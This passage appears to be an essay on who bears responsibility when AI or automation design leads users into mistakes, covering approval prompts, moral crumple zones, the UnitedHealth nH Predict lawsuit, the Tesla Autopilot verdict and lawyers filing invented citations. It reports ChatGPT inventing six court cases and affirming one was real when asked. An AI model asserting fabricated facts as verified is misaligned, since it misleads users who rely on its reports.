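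Even a guard may not carry over to AI. A guard on a gear switch works because it makes the pilot pause, and the pilot knows that the wheels should stay down. A request for approval helps only if the user can tell whether the action is a good one. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, required its operator to confirm actions. Software flaws still led to six overdoses, three of them fatal, according to Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026). The machine often halted with poorly explained errors, so its operators had no good way to check what they were confirming.

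If the problem is judgement, training might do more than redesign. Sam (2025), in *"AI" is bad UX*, says that the people who get reliable work out of language models nearly always have a programming background and treat computers with constant suspicion. But Sam blames the interface for everyone else's trouble, because a program that converses like a person encourages users to assume that it is trying its best and that it has checked its work when it says it has. On this view, programmers have learned to ignore a misleading cue. Sam gives an impression rather than data, and the incident on Amazon's retail site suggests that professional engineers can make such mistakes too.

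The best answer to the objection is that the cockpit research covered false beliefs as well as slips. Pilots who misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet believed the wrong number, and Fitts and Jones still looked for the cause in the dial. Aviation also did more than change a single knob, as the NTSB's list of remedies for the Beech aircraft shows. Designers can't mark every false answer, but they can change what people see when they decide. Cohoon (2026) gives the example of the "diff", which shows users exactly what a coding agent proposes to change before they accept it.

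Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that what people can see, stop or undo depends on how an organisation sets up an agent as well as on the model. They sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent worked alone between check-ins, so adding an approval step alone will not eliminate any of them. Like Fitts and Jones's evidence, theirs consists of failures that somebody noticed and reported, with no record of how often the same systems worked.

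AI companies are better placed to fill that gap than the wartime psychologists were, because software can log every request, approval and reversal. Sellen and Horvitz propose using such records to measure automation bias. The relevant figure is the share of harmful requests that users approve. The share of all requests approved would be misleading, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a user who reads them all and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99%, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A company could measure how many harmful requests get through by planting test requests that users ought to refuse but that do no damage if approved, much as instructors inject faults into flight simulators.

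The same method could test the claim that redesign prevents more mistakes than warnings or training. That claim is the least supported part of the causal argument. The drivers who ignored Tesla's alerts show that warnings can fail, but not that a redesign would have done better. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society criticizes blaming users, but it also wants developers to provide training and repeat it whenever the software changes. A fair test would give one group of users a new interface and another group the old one with training, and count how many of the planted requests each group approved.

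## Who is responsible when design causes the mistake

Even perfect records of user behavior would settle only part of the argument about AI. The label "pilot error" combines three questions: what caused the harm, who could best prevent a repeat, and who deserves blame or must pay. Each question can point to a different person or company. When the Baron's landing gear collapsed at Stevensville, the pilot's hand had triggered the retraction. If the lever had no guard, Beech or the owner could have fitted one. An insurer may have paid for the damaged wing without having done anything wrong.

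Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) that human error is a symptom of trouble deeper in a system. An investigation should therefore start with the error rather than end there. The investigator works out what the person could see, what they knew and what they were trying to do, on the assumption that the action made sense at the time. If it made sense to one competent person, it will probably make sense to the next one in the same position, so firing the first changes little.

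Looking at the circumstances that made a pilot's mistake understandable is a good way to find causes and remedies, but it can't settle blame. Designers have deadlines, budgets and managers, and their decisions usually made sense to them too. If understandable circumstances excuse every pilot, they also excuse every designer.

### The argument for moving responsibility

Shifting responsibility away from the user takes a further argument, with three premises:

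1. The developer or deployer could have foreseen the mistake.
2. The developer or deployer could have prevented it at reasonable cost.
3. The user could not reasonably have avoided it.

A developer or deployer who could have foreseen the mistake and afforded to prevent it shares responsibility for it. The user is also responsible, unless they had no real chance to avoid it. If neither side could have prevented the mistake, nobody deserves blame, although the law may still make someone pay.

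Almost any cause looks obvious after an accident, so the best evidence of foresight dates from before the harm. By 2016, Tesla had such evidence about Autopilot in an email from its president. Developers of general-purpose chatbots can't list every use in advance, but they can foresee the kinds of mistakes users might make, such as believing a fluent but false answer.

To judge whether a precaution would have been reasonable, US lawyers often use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose an AI agent asks for approval before each action, and each request takes the user ten seconds. A million requests take about 2,800 hours. If they stop ten harmful actions, the precaution is worthwhile only if those actions would have caused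 an average loss of more than about 280 hours of work each. Deleting a company's live database could easily cause that much loss, but sending a clumsy email would not. The formula therefore supports requiring approval for drastic actions, but not for every action.

Companies often argue that the user could have prevented the mistake because the system gave a warning or had a "human in the loop", a person who approves the system's actions or can override them. These safeguards give the user a real chance to prevent the mistake only if the user has time to act, enough information to recognise the problem and the freedom to refuse.

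### When a person signs off

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what happens when those conditions are missing. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

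*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* also describes how people who have been out of the loop lack the awareness to take over well. Yet Sellen and Horvitz want the human to keep final responsibility. They concede that human oversight doesn't always improve results, and value it partly because it makes clear who is accountable. That reason is risky because a company can make someone accountable just by writing it into a job description, while giving that person real control takes time, training and good design.

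Elish's idea explains why blame so often falls on the nearest person, but it doesn't prove that any particular operator is innocent. Proving innocence takes separate evidence about how much control the operator had. The operator's degree of control is also the main factual dispute in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth.

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of US public health insurance mainly for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the program in place of physicians to refuse coverage.

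UnitedHealth Group denies this in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). By its account, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. Only naviHealth's physicians, of whom there are about 122, can refuse care, and they judge each case without relying on nH Predict. But the coordinators do use the program to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, so even by the company's account, a prediction can affect when a patient comes up for possible refusal.

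Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint alleges the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health publication STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For one patient with a projected stay of 20 days, that is about five hours, though a target for the average of many patients would leave more room for judgement. If the allegations are true, a coordinator could recognise a bad projection but would risk their job by acting on it, so having a human in the loop gave patients little protection.

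So far, though, UnitedHealth has not blamed its reviewers. It says they made the decisions and made them properly. The reviewers would become a moral crumple zone if the decisions proved wrong and the company blamed them for decisions they had not been free to make differently.

The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about staff incentives, oversight of the program, and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. These documents should be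 much better evidence of how free the reviewers were than either side's assertions.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the increase which was responsible.

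A verdict is at least a year away. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and told both sides to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the court postponed an expert deadline by a month and asked for a proposal on further extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of major filings up to 18 September includes no ruling on class status or the merits.

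UnitedHealth Group's latest pleading, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), adds a defence that the patients' own negligence caused or contributed to any losses. Defence lawyers routinely list every argument they might need, so this is weak evidence of what the company believes. But people can be blamed even when, like these patients, they never operated the program. *Designed to Blame*, by nassoskappa, recounts how a fraud-risk model that used nationality as a factor led officials to demand tens of thousands of euros from families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

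### A jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In August 2025 a Miami jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the defence law firm WSHB calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

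The jury ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation, which implies that it valued the whole loss at about $130 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, so more than four-fifths of the award against Tesla reflects the jury's view of its conduct rather than its share of the fault for the crash.

According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, Tesla said the plaintiffs blamed the car when the driver, McGee, had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day. Tesla also argued that McGee overrode Autopilot with his foot on the accelerator. These are good reasons to hold him responsible. He needed no special knowledge to leave the phone on the floor or pull over, so he had a real chance to prevent the crash.

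But a driver's admission doesn't show that there was nothing the manufacturer could have done. The suspensions for inattentive drivers that Tesla added in 2023 suggest that it could have set a stricter limit earlier. It is less certain that such a limit would have stopped McGee, because he may have looked away only once. The evidence supports shared responsibility, but not any exact division of it.

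Percentages of fault are easy to misread as measurements of cause. They must add up to 100, but if the crash required both a distracted driver and a system that let him stay distracted, removing either one would have prevented all of it. A driver can therefore deserve most of the blame even when the manufacturer, which can reach every car with one software update, is better placed to prevent the next crash.

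In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and notes that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer with a third of the fault in one crash may have the same share in many others, while each driver is responsible only for their own crash.

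The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Its best argument is that engineers can design to a published standard but can't predict what a jury may prefer years later. But if following industry practice were enough, an entire industry could escape liability by being slow to adopt safety features. Judge Learned Hand rejected that excuse in 1932, when he held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few other owners supplied radios.

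Electrek, which covers electric vehicles, considers the verdict important because jurors saw internal Tesla evidence and weighed how the company had marketed Autopilot. Marketing also affects the user's chance of avoiding a mistake, because a manual's warning to stay alert is weaker if the advertising suggests drivers needn't.

### The duty to check

Hospitals and airlines have long needed a rule for which mistakes to excuse. Under "just culture", an approach that the psychologist James Reason and the engineer and lawyer David Marx helped develop, managers console a person who made a slip, coach one who drifted into a risky shortcut, and punish one who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. Managers can also ask whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. Other pilots often would have made the same mistake as those who confused the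 wheel and flap controls.

Dekker's main objection is that the answer depends on who gives it. A manager who decides that an employee was reckless may also be protecting the organisation. The same conflict of interest arises when a developer judges mistakes made with its own product, as Amazon did when it blamed the AWS outages on user error.

Other critics think the approach has become too forgiving. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two physicians known for their work on patient safety, argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that hospitals should penalise staff who habitually skip proven precautions such as washing their hands. They suggested a one-week suspension from treating patients as a first penalty. But they said the hospital must first teach the rule, redesign the work so that the rule is easy to follow, and check compliance fairly.

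The case for holding users responsible is clearest when lawyers file citations invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research on a brief that cited six court decisions that did not exist. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 fine on Schwartz, a colleague who had signed the brief, and their firm. Federal rules already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing, and a search in a full legal database would have exposed the problem within minutes. Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was, but he was relying on the same tool that had made the error.

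The design helped cause the mistake, because ChatGPT presented invented cases in the format of real ones. But the lawyers had the time, skill and authority to meet their duty to check, so the argument for shifting responsibility away from them fails. Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He was much harsher about the lawyers' decision to stand by the cases after the other side had questioned them. Just culture similarly distinguishes between being fooled and persisting in the face of evidence.

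The practice continued after the fine, despite wide publicity and penalties that were often larger. By late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of similar cases in a public database. Even a fair sanction can prevent few mistakes. Developers could add an automatic check for citations, which, unlike most statements, can be matched against a record. The check would miss real cases that the AI had misdescribed, so lawyers would still have to read the cases.

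### What blaming the AI can reveal

People also blame the AI itself. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that AI cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair. They add that treating it as responsible would let designers and executives escape blame. But they argue that institutions should learn from the public's reaction instead of dismissing it as scapegoating, because how people blame AI can be evidence about what failed.

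Some people blame a system because they don't understand how it works, which suggests poor transparency. Others complain that it overruled them or they couldn't intervene, which suggests it took too much authority away from people. The allegation that UnitedHealth's staff could not depart from the projections is an example of this second complaint. Condemnation, the judgement that a system did something morally unacceptable, calls for a review of the rules for its use as well as a technical fix. Killoran and Park connect these complaints to existing law, under which developers face product liability, deployers owe a duty of care, and users may bear part of a loss through their own negligence.

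Fitts and Jones did something similar with pilots' errors, but their accounts came from people who had made or seen the errors. Much public blame comes from people who have read only a headline.

Public blame is a good reason to open an investigation but a poor substitute for one, because it can mislead. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on refusals reversed on appeal, and that fewer than 1% of patients appeal. Together, the two figures mean that appeals have reversed fewer than 0.9% of all refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be applied to everyone else. In September 2026, public blame surged without any new failure when posts marked "BREAKING" repeated the claim. Potter (2026) explained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that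 the story dated from 2023.

### Where the excuse runs out

Someone who uses an AI system to commit fraud has not made a mistake, so the system's design can't excuse it. A fraudster who saw a warning had a chance to stop and rejected it. A developer that could have foreseen and easily prevented the fraud may share the responsibility, but that doesn't reduce the fraudster's.

Blame is harder to assign when the user ignored a warning. A line under every answer saying that the AI can make mistakes is true, but it doesn't help the user work out which answer to doubt. A lawyer who files a citation after being warned that it matches no known case has little excuse. Even a specific warning can be too hard to follow, though, if it requires staying vigilant for hours.

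Designers deserve the same fairness. If nobody could have predicted a failure, its first victim may have a claim to compensation but no good reason to call the developer careless. The developer loses that excuse once someone reports the problem. After the NTSB's 1980 letter about the gear controls, Beech could not plausibly have called the next such accident a surprise.

The most serious objection to excusing users is that they may then take less care. The danger is real when people choose how much effort to make, as lawyers do when they decide whether to look up a case. It is much smaller for slips. Pilots who grabbed the wrong lever were already risking their own safety, and the threat of a fine could hardly have made them much more careful.

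Punishing slips also makes people hide them. US aviation has used a compromise since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA by reporting it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.
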